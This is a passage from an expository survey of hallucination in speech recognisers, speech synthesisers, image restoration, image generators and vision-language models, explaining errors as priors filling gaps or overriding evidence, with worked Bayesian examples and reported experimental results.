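The search method also affects how often the model hallucinates. On speech with added sounds, switching from greedy decoding to a beam search with five partial transcripts raised the hallucination rate from 19.5% to 28.2%, with the same weights and recordings. The share of hallucinations that contained a stock phrase, such as "thanks for watching", rose from 25% to 53%. Beam search looks more thoroughly for a probable transcript, so this increase suggests that stock phrases are probable under the model and that greedy decoding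 sometimes misses them.

### Loops

Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, as in "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York". Barański and colleagues count such loops as hallucinations, while some earlier work treats them as a separate kind of error. Loops made up 9.1% of the hallucinations on audio with no speech. They occurred in 80% of the hallucinations that followed sounds added to recordings, but in only 34% of those that followed added silence, where stock phrases were more common.

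Loops fit the account poorly. Hardly anyone says a phrase a hundred times in a row, so a prior that matched real speech would make a long loop very improbable. Feedback is a more likely explanation, since each repetition becomes part of the text the decoder uses to predict the next token.

They also occur when there is speech to transcribe. Zolkepli made 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase recurs a known number of times. Large-v3 wrote the correct number of repetitions for nearly all of them. A smaller version called turbo, which has 4 decoder layers instead of 32, wrote at least 18 times as many repetitions as the clip contained in its worst 5% of clips. The two versions mostly fail on different recordings. Zolkepli also collected clips on which large-v3 looped, and turbo looped on only 17.2% of them.

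A version of Whisper adapted for word-for-word transcripts provides further evidence that loops have a cause of their own. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that this version wrote nothing harmful when tested on the recordings for which Koenecke and colleagues had found invented text, but that it looped on 10 of them. Deleting every token that lasted less than 50 milliseconds removed the loops.

### Training for silence and training for discrimination

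If Whisper transcribes silence as words because its training data rarely paired silence with an empty transcript, the obvious remedy is to train it on such pairs. The Malaysian developer Mesolitica included non-speech audio when it adapted turbo to Malay. Of the five versions Zolkepli compared, Mesolitica's produced words least often, on 16.7% of the silent clips and 9.3% of the everyday sounds.

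Zolkepli also tested the reverse case, in which a voice really says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. He collected 40,891 of these phrases, had speech synthesisers read several thousand of them aloud, and checked whether each recogniser could transcribe them. The quiet version recovered 41.1% of the phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3 and 68.0% for the turbo model it came from. It produced no text for 58% of the clips with repeated speech. In his view, it had only become less likely to produce text and had not learned to detect silence.

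Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the invented recogniser from the worked example is given a faint recording of someone saying "take two tablets", with likelihoods of 0.1 for an empty transcript, 0.02 for "thank you for watching" and 0.3 for the spoken phrase. With its original prior, it gives the spoken phrase a probability of 80%. Suppose training on silent clips then raises the prior for an empty transcript from 5% to 80% and changes nothing else. The spoken phrase drops to 16%, the empty transcript rises to 81%, and the recogniser deletes real speech. On the clear recording, it would still give the spoken phrase 99.5%. Raising the prior for silence therefore causes deletions when the speech is weak or brief.

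The Malay version is a poor test of this idea, because adapting it to Malay also ruined it for most other languages, and the test phrases cover 83. Zolkepli's own experiments are a better test. He trained large-v3 further in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 clips of the stock phrases spoken aloud. Adding the clips reduced the number of words the model wrote for real recordings without voices in 31 of the 33 pairs, and raised the number of phrases recovered in 32. Without the clips, no run recovered more than 60.2% of the phrases, even though most runs were as accurate as before on ordinary read English. Training without the clips therefore harmed recognition of short phrases but mostly not of long, clear sentences, much as in the calculation.

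Zolkepli's preferred run reduced how often words appeared over silence from 61.9% to 2.4%, and over the voice-free recordings from 99.9% to 47.8%. The 99.9% starting figure is so high because large-v3 had already failed on many of those recordings. Phrase recovery rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. The counterpart run without spoken phrases produced words over only 15.0% of the voice-free recordings, but it recovered just 51.1% of the phrases. All 66 runs did worse than the original model on a test across 58 languages.

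The experiment does not show why the spoken phrases help. Adding them also lowered the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, and no comparison run added the same amount of other speech. The benefit may come from training on spoken examples of these phrases, as Zolkepli believes, or from training on more speech of any kind. The recovery test also uses synthetic voices like those in the training clips, so it may overstate the result.

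Training on non-speech alone may do less harm if it changes less of the model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrained only the few decoder components that contributed most to inventions. Aparin and colleagues report that this lowered the rate on the city sounds to 15.5%, from 96.0% for the unmodified model, with almost no loss on read English. But Zolkepli's results show that a model can keep its accuracy on read English while losing accuracy on short phrases and other languages, so testing on read English is not enough.

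### What the activations reveal

On this account, the problem lies in the decoder, which keeps generating text when the encoder gives it no useful information. Aparin and colleagues tested whether the encoder's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a clip, already differ between non-speech clips that lead to invented text and those that do not. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations with a small number of features drawn from a set of 10,240, and trained a simple classifier on those features. Given one clip of each kind, the classifier identified the one that led to invented text about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on the last layers of the encoder, and 50 to 100 features were enough.

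They then changed ten of these features in each of two late layers while Whisper was running. On 26,963 test clips, the hallucination rate fell from 86.9% to 27.3%. But the word error rate on clear recordings of read English rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, and the character error rate on one Chinese test rose from 9% to 60%, perhaps because the autoencoder's training data included no Chinese.

The result complicates the idea that the decoder receives no evidence. For some non-speech sounds, the encoder apparently produces a signal that makes the decoder more likely to produce text, so those cases involve misleading evidence as well as a strong prior. The end of the encoder also seems important in two recognisers of a different design. Sayed and colleagues found that skipping the encoder's last stage garbled the output, while skipping middle stages made little difference.

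The decoder also matters. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found four directions in the activations of one decoder layer that separate clips with invented text from clips that Whisper correctly leaves blank. Removing those directions raises Whisper's no-speech estimate, so the filter rejects more clips. On one set of everyday sounds, the rate of invented text dropped from 44.3% to 1.5%, but Whisper also rejected 10.5% of clearly spoken sentences. When they applied the change only to clips that Whisper already rated somewhat likely to be empty, the rate of invented text was 8.4% and Whisper rejected 2.9% of clearly spoken sentences.

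*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of detecting hallucinations that people had marked in Whisper's transcripts of real speech. Using the decoder's activations worked better than examining the text or asking a language model about it. Whisper's activations therefore contain usable information, not visible in the transcript, about when the transcript is unfounded.

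### When the audio is clear

Some newer recognisers feed the audio into a large language model, and these can make errors even when the speech is clearly audible. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes recognisers that translate part of a sentence that mixes Mandarin and English, or that carry out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. Both kinds of error are conflicts. The researchers built the test set by selecting failures, so it does not show how often such failures occur in normal use.

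Making the language model bigger may not help. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) suggests that larger speech models hallucinate more, and attributes this to stronger language priors. It also reports that closer links between the sound and the text kept the language model from relying on its prior alone.

### Synthetic speech that leaves its text

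Speech synthesisers drop words, repeat them, or continue past the end of the text, usually in a fluent, natural voice. They do this even though the text to be read is complete and exact, which seems to leave no gap.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech*, studied synthesisers that produce sound token by token, predicting each token from the text, a sample of the voice to imitate and the sound produced so far. At every step, the researchers also computed the prediction without the text. The difference between the chosen token's log-probabilities with and without the text is the contrast measure from the previous chapter, applied to one token at a time.

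Liu and colleagues found the first error in each faulty recording and compared it with the correct speech just before it. The contrast averaged 1.24 for the token immediately before a correct boundary between characters (the test sentences are Chinese) and 1.01 where the first error began. If the logarithms are natural, the text made the chosen token about 3.5 times as probable at the correct boundary and 2.7 times as probable at the start of the error. Over an entire erroneous stretch, the contrast was slightly higher than over correct speech. They suggest that the text regains its influence but can no longer correct the speech, because the program is continuing from the wrong sounds.

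The text is available throughout but has too little effect at one moment, so this looks more like a brief conflict than a gap. Liu and colleagues say the finding is a correlation. Hard passages might both weaken the contrast and cause errors, and the timing of each error is only approximate.

If errors occur because the text has too little influence, strengthening that influence should prevent some of them. Plain contrastive decoding strengthens it by ranking the program's 25 most probable tokens only by how much the text raised their probability. On a set of difficult Chinese sentences, this raised the character error rate from 8.1% to 8.7%, made the voice less like the sample and shortened the speech to 66% of its usual length in tokens.

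Suppose, for example, that in the middle of a long vowel the program gives "continue the vowel" a probability of 0.80 and "start the next sound" 0.05 with the text, and 0.80 and 0.01 without it. The text has made no difference to the vowel but has made the next sound five times as probable, so ranking by contrast alone puts the next sound first and cuts the vowel short. How long to hold a vowel or a pause depends largely on the preceding sound and on what the program has learned about speech, and plain contrastive decoding penalises that knowledge.

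Liu and colleagues therefore keep the original prediction and add a correction to it. For the 25 most probable tokens, the score is

score = log p(with text) + α · (1 − C) · max(0, log p(with text) − log p(without text))

The correction only ever raises a token's score. Its strength, α, is 1 in most of the experiments. C is the total probability that the text-free prediction gives to those 25 tokens, so the correction shrinks when the two predictions largely agree. In the vowel example, if those two tokens are the only candidates, C is 0.81, and continuing the vowel is still favored by about twelve to one.

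On the difficult sentences, this reduced character errors from 8.1% to 6.9% and kept 87% of the usual number of tokens. Leaving out C reduced errors further, to 6.4%, but kept only 78% of the tokens. Across four synthesisers and three test sets, errors always fell. The largest reduction was 55.6%, from 6.83% to 3.03% of words, for a synthesiser called Llasa reading English; the smallest was from 1.01% to 0.97%. Whisper transcribed the English speech for this count, so some of the errors may be Whisper's. In a separate test on the difficult sentences, 25 listeners who could see the text preferred the corrected speech by 0.64 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

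## Do image restoration and image generation fit the account?

In image restoration, unlike speech, one can calculate exactly what the evidence leaves open. Researchers describe the damage to an image as

y = A(x) + n

where x is the original, A is the process that blurred, shrank or masked it, n is random noise, and y is what the program receives. (These are the usual letters in imaging. They reverse those in Bayes' rule above, where x was the evidence and y the output.) Researchers call y the measurement, because in medicine it often consists of a scanner's raw readings. Working back from y to x is an inverse problem.

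### What the measurement leaves open

Suppose A replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average, there is no noise, and one of the averages is 50 on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The original pair could have been (50, 50), (20, 80), (80, 20) or any other pair that adds up to 100. Each pair consists of a part that the average records and a part that it loses:

(20, 80) = (50, 50) + (−30, +30)

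The second part averages to zero, so it has no effect on y. All such lost parts together form the null space of A, which is often very large. Baker and Kanade's face program had to produce 12,288 pixel values from 192, which left 12,096 independent quantities to be determined from the training faces.

If the original pair was (20, 80), a program can go wrong in several ways:

| Output | Average | Agrees with the measurement | Agrees with the original |
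|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 80) | 60 | no | no |
| (80, 20) | 50 | yes | no |
| (50, 50) | 50 | yes | no, but adds no false edge |

The output (80, 20) has the edge the wrong way round, and no comparison with y would reveal the mistake.

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses this split to define hallucination in medical scans. Its baseline is the estimate that uses no prior and sets the lost part to zero, here (50, 50). A hallucination is either a departure from that baseline in the part that the measurement records, or an error in what the program adds to the lost part. One can compute the first from y alone, but the second requires the original. The paper also treats a part as lost if A records it so faintly that noise would swamp it.

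Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, call the two kinds intrinsic and extrinsic, terms borrowed from work on text. On the prior-filling account, an intrinsic hallucination is usually a conflict, because the program overrode evidence it had, while an extrinsic one comes from a gap in the evidence. The remedies differ too. A program can correct the recorded part by forcing its output to agree with the measurement, as Bhadra and colleagues point out, but this constraint has no effect on the lost part.

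Agreement with the measurement can even be misleading. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues planted hallucinations in reconstructions of 1,450 brain images that they had degraded to resemble the output of a weak scanner. In the altered patches, the extrinsic hallucinations matched the measurement better than ordinary reconstructions did (a mean squared error of 0.003 against 0.006), although they were nearly twice as far from the original (0.041 against 0.022). Two experts who tried to tell altered images from ordinary ones were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Because the researchers planted the errors, these figures don't measure how often such errors occur in practice.

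The invented part is wrong more often when the prior suits the case poorly. Bhadra and colleagues simulated a magnetic resonance scanner that takes a third of the usual readings, and trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains to reconstruct the rest. On new adult images, the network recovered fine structures that two methods without training data smoothed away. On images of children with epilepsy, from different scanners, it lost that advantage and drew false structures. The simulated scanner skipped the same readings both times, so the network had just as much to fill in, but adult brains were a poorer guide to the children's. One false structure appeared with all three methods, but Bhadra and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it came from noise in the readings.

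They do count the smoothing of fine structures as hallucination, because it gets the lost part wrong. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) exclude blur and missing texture in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*. They define a hallucination as content that looks meaningful, that the program has introduced or amplified, and that departs from the original in a way the measurement does not justify. Their Type I covers visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot in the output alone, and Type II covers plausible details that a viewer can detect only by comparing the output with the original.

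Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) see no consensus on how to detect or measure hallucinations. Unlike the other definitions, theirs, in *CHEM*, takes the program's uncertainty into account. They put a range around each feature of the output, calibrated on other images so that it contains the true value in, say, 90% of cases. They then measure how far the true value lies outside the range. If a program outputs 80 where the true value is 20, this counts as a hallucination with a range of ±30 but not with a range of ±70.

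Some restoration programs apply Bayes' rule almost literally, with a diffusion model trained on clean pictures as a separate prior. As they remove noise, they combine two corrections:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first term on the right, called the score, moves the picture towards something typical of the training set, and the second moves it towards agreement with the measurement.

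Jin and colleagues argue that unsupported details can enter through the prior's correction and survive the measurement's correction. In one of their examples, the standard method added part of a pair of glasses to a blurred face. They made the prior's correction more cautious and left the rule for the measurement's correction unchanged. People then compared the two versions' results on faces with a missing square half as wide as the picture. The cautious version won 91.9% of the comparisons in which a majority had a preference, a figure that leaves out ties, which were common in a similar test on blurred photographs of other subjects. Because only the use of the prior changed, the improvement is good evidence that the prior supplies at least some of the invented content.

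### Blurred averages and sharp guesses

A program that has correctly worked out which originals are possible must still choose one picture to show, so two programs can make the same inference and show different pictures. Suppose the original's two pixels are equally likely to be (20, 80) or (80, 20). A program that shows the average, (50, 50), is always wrong by 30 at each pixel, a squared error of 900. A program that picks one of the two sharp pairs at random is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 60 at each pixel, so its average squared error is ½ × 3,600 = 1,800. Its picture always looks like a possible original, but its expected squared error is double that of the average.

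Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved that realism has a similar price in restoration generally. They measure uncertainty by entropy power:

N(X | Y) = (1 / 2πe) · e^(2h(X | Y) / d)

Here X is the original, Y is the measurement, d is the number of pixel values, and h is the entropy, which increases as the possible originals become more spread out. For a single quantity with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the entropy power equals the variance. N(X | Y) is the inherent uncertainty of the problem, which no method can remove. A method's uncertainty is the entropy power of its error, X̂ − X, where X̂ is the restored image.

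The measure of perceptual quality, P, is the difference between the distribution of restored images and the distribution of possible originals for the same measurement. P is zero when the distributions are identical, in which case nobody could tell a restored image from a real one.

Their worked example has a single pixel. The original comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². Given the measurement, the possible originals have mean Y/(1 + σ²) and variance σ²/(1 + σ²). If σ² is 1 and the measurement is 2, they centre on 1 with a variance of 0.5. A program that always answers 1 has the lowest possible error variance, 0.5, but its answers do not vary as real pixels do. It can make them more realistic by adding random variation with variance v. This variation is independent of the original, so the variances add:

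| Variance added (v) | Distance from perfect realism (P) | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

In this example P = (0.5 + v) / (2√(0.5v)) − 1. Solving for the smallest v that achieves a given P leads to the general formula for the minimum uncertainty:

U(P) = N(X | Y) · [1 + (P + 1 − √((P + 1)² − 1))²]

At P = 0 this is twice the inherent uncertainty, and it falls towards the inherent uncertainty as P grows.

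The theorem extends the lower limit to any distribution of images and any kind of damage. If P is measured by a quantity called the Rényi divergence, the minimum uncertainty is at least η(P) · N(X | Y), where

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

This factor is 2 at P = 0 and approaches 1 as P grows, so an output with perfect perceptual quality has at least twice the inherent uncertainty. As in the example, this is because a perfectly realistic output is a second, independent draw from the possible originals, so its difference from the true original includes the spread of both.

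If the measurement fully determines the original image, the inherent uncertainty is zero and realism need not add any error. The extra error therefore depends on how much the measurement leaves undetermined, as the prior-filling account would suggest. But it also depends on the requirement that the output look realistic, because a program could avoid the extra error by showing the blurred average.

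Cohen and colleagues treat uncertainty as a measure of hallucination, which is only partly justified. Entropy power measures how spread out the errors are and ignores their average size, so making every pixel 40 points too bright would not worsen a program's score. It is also zero if one part of the image is known exactly, however uncertain the rest is. In the noise-free averaging example, the theorem is therefore useful only if one applies entropy power to the lost part alone.

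Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. They tested methods for enlarging photographs fourfold on 100 standard images, and none combined low uncertainty with high scores for perceptual quality. Among the best methods, small gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. Diffusion models that filled in missing areas showed a similar pattern. These comparisons use an upper bound on entropy because entropy is hard to estimate for whole images. Direct estimates on small patches agreed with the results.

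### When a common pattern beats the prompt

Images made from prompts can involve both gaps and conflicts. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls unrequested defaults "attribute hallucination", such as consistently showing "a doctor" as a man in a white coat. It is debatable, though, whether invention that the user asked for counts as hallucination. If the user states a detail and the picture shows something more common instead, the prompt supplied the evidence, so the error looks like a conflict.

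A model can be prone to filling gaps with common patterns without being prone to overriding what the user wrote. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested four image models on prompts that left details open to stereotyping. GPT Image 2 had the highest score for stereotyped defaults, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, yet 99.6% of its pictures matched the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 scored slightly lower on stereotypes, at 3.22, but only 77.9% of its pictures matched.

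Clocks are a good test for conflicts, because advertisements nearly always show them at 10:10 and one can check the time in the picture. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image models for three identical clocks in a row, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The description of the clocks stayed the same, and only the request about the time changed. Two AI readers, who did not know which times he had requested, read every clock and agreed on 96% of them. The results for 20 current models were:

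| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words plus a drawn diagram | 75% | 2% |

The first row estimates the prior, since the prompt gave no evidence about the time. Digits moved the models away from it, but usually not all the way. The diagram worked much better, as expected if stronger evidence can outweigh a prior.

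However, the prior for 10:10 explains only some of the errors. When the prompt gave times in digits, 43% of individual clocks were right and 25% showed 10:10, so fewer than half of the wrong clocks showed 10:10. The model Ideogram 4.5 made errors even though it had only a weak tendency towards 10:10. When Cazzaniga gave no time, it set only 2 of 54 clocks to 10:10 on one of the two platforms he used. On the other platform, it still got none of nine images fully right when he gave the times in digits.

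Other models fit the idea of a conflict better. MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, gave the time in digits or described the hands. With the diagram, all nine of its images were fully correct, so it could draw the requested times. By contrast, two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every requested time from text alone.

A clock that seems to the user to conflict with the prompt may be closer to a gap inside the model, if the words convey little about the angles of the hands. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested four older models in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. Both hands were within 6 degrees of the requested position in fewer than 1% of the models' clocks. The researchers then gave one of these models the angles directly, as numbers translated into special tokens, and trained it on clocks with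 known hand positions. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. The same approach raised accuracy on fractions of round objects, such as part of a pizza, from roughly 20% to 89.5%. Part of the gain may come from the extra training, but the result suggests that the original text input conveyed angles poorly.

Image models also do poorly on requests unrelated to clocks that contradict ordinary experience. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,092 scenarios in which the prompt either followed a familiar law, such as a law of physics, or changed it and described what the picture should then show. All 14 models did worse on the changed version. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of the two AI judges scored Nano Banana Pro 0.95 on the ordinary version and 0.67 on the changed one, and Qwen-Image 0.83 and 0.35. The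 scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, since a model that failed the ordinary version of a scenario automatically got zero for the changed one.

Lei and colleagues also tested how much of this comes from learned associations. They replaced familiar nouns with descriptions, which should help if the nouns trigger familiar images. Scores rose for all ten models, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. In a simpler test with pairs of concepts, scores were 0.92 to 0.99 for common combinations and 0.80 to 0.90 for rare ones, a clear but modest drop. The models also did badly at following rules about abstract symbols, even when the rules were ordinary, with a best score of 0.61. Common patterns therefore override stated details, but many failures on unusual requests probably come from trouble applying a rule at all.

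### Extra fingers and garbled lettering

Some of the best-known faults in generated images occur when no evidence is missing or overridden. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models with no prompt or measurement to follow. If such a model has learned the right prior, sampling from that prior gives a good result.

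Their simplest dataset consists of single numbers drawn from three narrow Gaussian peaks, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest peak, so it practically never occurs. After training on 50,000 numbers, the model produced mostly valid values but also some between neighbouring peaks. The researchers call this mode interpolation (a mode is a peak in the distribution).

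The cause is an error in the learned score, the direction in which the model moves a sample as it removes noise. Between the peaks at 1 and 2, the true score points toward 1 for samples below 1.5 and toward 2 for samples above it, with an abrupt jump at 1.5. The network learned a smooth curve instead of the jump, so its push near 1.5 is too weak and some samples stay there. When the researchers replaced the network with the exact formula for the score, no samples landed between the peaks.

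These errors are a misfit, because the learned prior gives some probability to things that never occur. They became rarer with more training data and more denoising steps, and were rarer between peaks that were further apart. More data would not close the gaps in restoration in the same way, because no number of training photographs can show whether a particular averaged pair was (20, 80) or (80, 20).

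Generated images contained similar errors. In one dataset, each image had three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon, and each shape appeared with a probability of one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. The blending here took place in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The evidence that interpolation causes the errors in hands is weaker, and consists mainly of their resemblance to the errors in shapes and the partial success of a detector.

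A diffusion model predicts the finished picture at every step, and the detector measures how much that prediction changes. The prediction settles towards the end for valid samples but keeps changing for hallucinated ones, so high variance over a chosen range of steps suggests a hallucination. On the synthetic data, filtering by this variance removed over 95% of hallucinated samples and kept 96% of valid ones. If only 5% of the pictures were faulty, however, a filter with these rates would discard nearly as many valid pictures as faulty ones.

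For images of hands, the detector removed 80% of the faulty images and kept 81% of the valid ones. Of the 128 images the researchers had labelled, 40 were faulty, so filtering would reduce the faulty share from 31% to about 10%.

Garbled lettering is a related fault, in which each letter looks right but together they spell nothing. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, reproduced it by training models on images that followed artificial rules. In one test, each training image showed a row of parentheses with an even number of each kind. The models soon drew clear parentheses, but with rows of 16, only about half of the generated images obeyed the rule, the rate expected by chance. With rows of eight, the model eventually copied many training images, but a quarter of its output still broke the rule.

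In another test, each training image contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. Random digits would satisfy this rule 6.7% of the time. One type of network produced images that satisfied it 20.6% of the time and another about 90%, but nearly all of the valid images repeated combinations from the training set. Fewer than 0.5% showed valid combinations that were not in that set.

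Lu and colleagues traced the problem to how the networks remove noise. They measured what share of the network's output for one symbol depended on that symbol's own area of the picture. For the less accurate network, the share stayed above 75% throughout training. For the more accurate one, it started high and fell at about the time accuracy rose. Both networks could in principle use the whole picture, so their design did not force them to work locally.

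Training seems to favour this local approach when one symbol gives little information about any other. In a long row of parentheses, knowing one reveals nothing about any other single one, and the rule appears only across the whole row. Lu and colleagues proved that, under this condition, early training pushes a simple two-layer network towards treating each symbol separately. Once the network does so completely, further training does not push it to change.

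Letters in real words do depend on their neighbours, but models trained on 1,000 common English words or 1,000 Chinese characters went through the same stages: blurry shapes, then clear but meaningless combinations, and finally copies of the training data. An approximate version of the measurement also showed strong local dependence when two large image models, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew text. Local dependence might also contribute to extra fingers, since a network that draws each finger mainly from its immediate surroundings could easily draw too many, but neither study tested this explanation against interpolation.

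## Does text fit the account, with a source and without one?

Some text generators work from a source, such as a document or a photograph, and others rely only on what they learned in training. The prior-filling account is easier to test with a source, because researchers can change the source and see whether the text changes with it.

### Telling a model what is in the picture

Many of these tests use vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Researchers can edit the image while keeping the question the same, or keep the image and change which answer would be likely without it.

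In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both the evidence and the opposing expectation. They generated 124 everyday scenes, each with one object that seems out of place, and asked models whether that object was there. They strengthened the evidence by cropping the picture, first to the object and its immediate surroundings and then to the object alone. They strengthened the opposing expectation by adding a sentence before the question, saying that the user suspects, believes or is certain that the picture contains no such object. With the neutral question and the uncropped picture included, there are four levels of expectation and three levels of evidence, tested in every combination.

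Four sizes of the InternVL2.5 model were tested on the full grid. Tighter crops reduced the number of wrong denials at every level of expectation, and stronger wording increased it with every crop. For most of the models, the three curves (one for each crop) were roughly parallel, so a clearer view helped by a similar amount whatever the user had claimed.

Bayes' rule predicts something close to this. For a yes-or-no question about an image x, one can write the rule as odds:

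p(no | x) / p(yes | x) = [p(x | no) / p(x | yes)] · [p(no) / p(yes)]

Suppose the odds of a wrong "no" are 1 to 4 with the full picture, a probability of 20%. If the user's claim multiplies those odds by four, the probability rises to 50%. If a crop divides the odds by four, the probability falls to 6% without the claim and 20% with it. The crop changes the odds by the same factor in both cases, but it lowers the error rate by 14 points without the claim and 30 points with it. Roughly parallel error rates are therefore consistent with the rule, but they don't test it precisely. The rule also predicts that the curves will converge when nearly every answer is wrong. This happened with one of the four models, which denied almost everything once the user was "certain".

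The grid measures denial of objects that are present, but hallucination usually means claiming to see objects that are absent. Wang and colleagues also tested for such claims by removing an object typical of each scene. As the statements grew stronger, several openly available models claimed more often that the missing object was there.

An outdated statement can also mislead a model. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed four models screenshots of professional software and asked which of four regions contained an item. They then added a sentence that placed the item in a wrong region, as if from an earlier view of the screen. Depending on the model and the wording, this sentence turned correct answers into wrong ones in 4.1% to 33.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% to 3.7% for irrelevant text. In 69% to 99% of these new errors, the models chose the region the sentence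 named. If the sentence had only distracted them, they would be expected to choose it about a third of the time, since there were three wrong regions.

The misleading sentence also changed the models' activations in a similar way across screenshots. When Gong and colleagues removed part of that change, the models returned to the correct answer in 60 of 66 cases, compared with 7 of 66 for a random change of the same size. The correction uses activations from a second run on the same screenshot without the misleading sentence, so it helps explain the errors but is not a practical remedy.

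In both studies, however, the "prior" is a sentence in the prompt. A prompt is evidence, so these experiments set one piece of evidence against another. A model that gives way to a user who is "certain" may be deferring to the user, which is a different fault from relying on what it learned in training. It is also a fault that stronger models show less. On a scale where 100 means no errors under any wording, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 81 and 91 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, and the open models between 8 and 66. (The scale also counts errors on the neutral question, so a low score does not come only from giving way.)

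### Familiar things with something changed

A better test needs a neutral question and an expectation the model already has. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier tests because their questions often contained the false suggestion. They instead altered pictures of familiar things, adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked the models to count the legs or stripes.

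Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about 76% of their answers matched the wrong answers Vo and colleagues had predicted. When a bird had an extra leg, accuracy was 1%. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, presumably because the background had cued what the models expected.

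Some of these expectations came from the rest of the picture rather than from training. One task used newly invented grids in which every cell but one followed a pattern, and the models often gave the odd cell the number that would have fit the pattern.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of images. In each pair, one image is normal and the other shows something with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. When people saw each image for only a few seconds, their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. On the altered images, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave some other wrong number, so 77%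 of the wrong answers were the number the prior predicts.

This looks like a conflict because people can easily count the ears, but the ears may not be as clear to the models. If the part of a model that processes the image fails to register the extra ears, the rest of the model has little information about them and gives the usual number, which would be a gap inside the model. Ordinary difficulty with counting also plays some part, because accuracy on the altered images fell from 69% for a count of two to 20% for counts of seven or more.

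The models also gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of cases) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). A missing leg may be weaker evidence against the usual number than an extra leg, because a leg that is not visible in a photograph is usually just hidden. This explanation would fit the account, but the researchers did not test it.

They tried four ways of making the models rely more on the picture:

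| Change | Models | Gain in accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 points |

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have some of the visual evidence but underuse it. In support, they found that attention to the relevant parts of the image was 35% higher in one model and 20% higher in another when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. But none of the changes recovers more than about a tenth of the 42-point drop. Two of the changes also give the model the location of the relevant parts, because blurring leaves only those parts sharp and the attention change relies on boxes that people drew around them. The experiment therefore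 shows that conflict explains some of the errors, but not how many are due to poor perception.

The two studies also differ on what triggers the expectation. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that recognising the animal in the picture is enough to trigger it. Vo and colleagues found that writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by a further two to six points.

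### Where the expectation takes over

Guo, Tang and colleagues (*FADE*, 2026) looked for the point inside a network where expectations learned from text override the image. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other words or from the image, and a feed-forward block then processes the result at each position separately. Guo and colleagues measured how far each part moved the prediction of an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, towards the correct answer about whether an object was present.

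On average, attention pushed the model towards the correct answer, both when its final answer was right (+1.2) and when it was wrong (+0.8). The feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 pushed the model towards the correct answer when its final answer was right (+8.4) and away from it when its final answer was wrong (−3.5). Guo and colleagues infer that these blocks are the source of the language prior.

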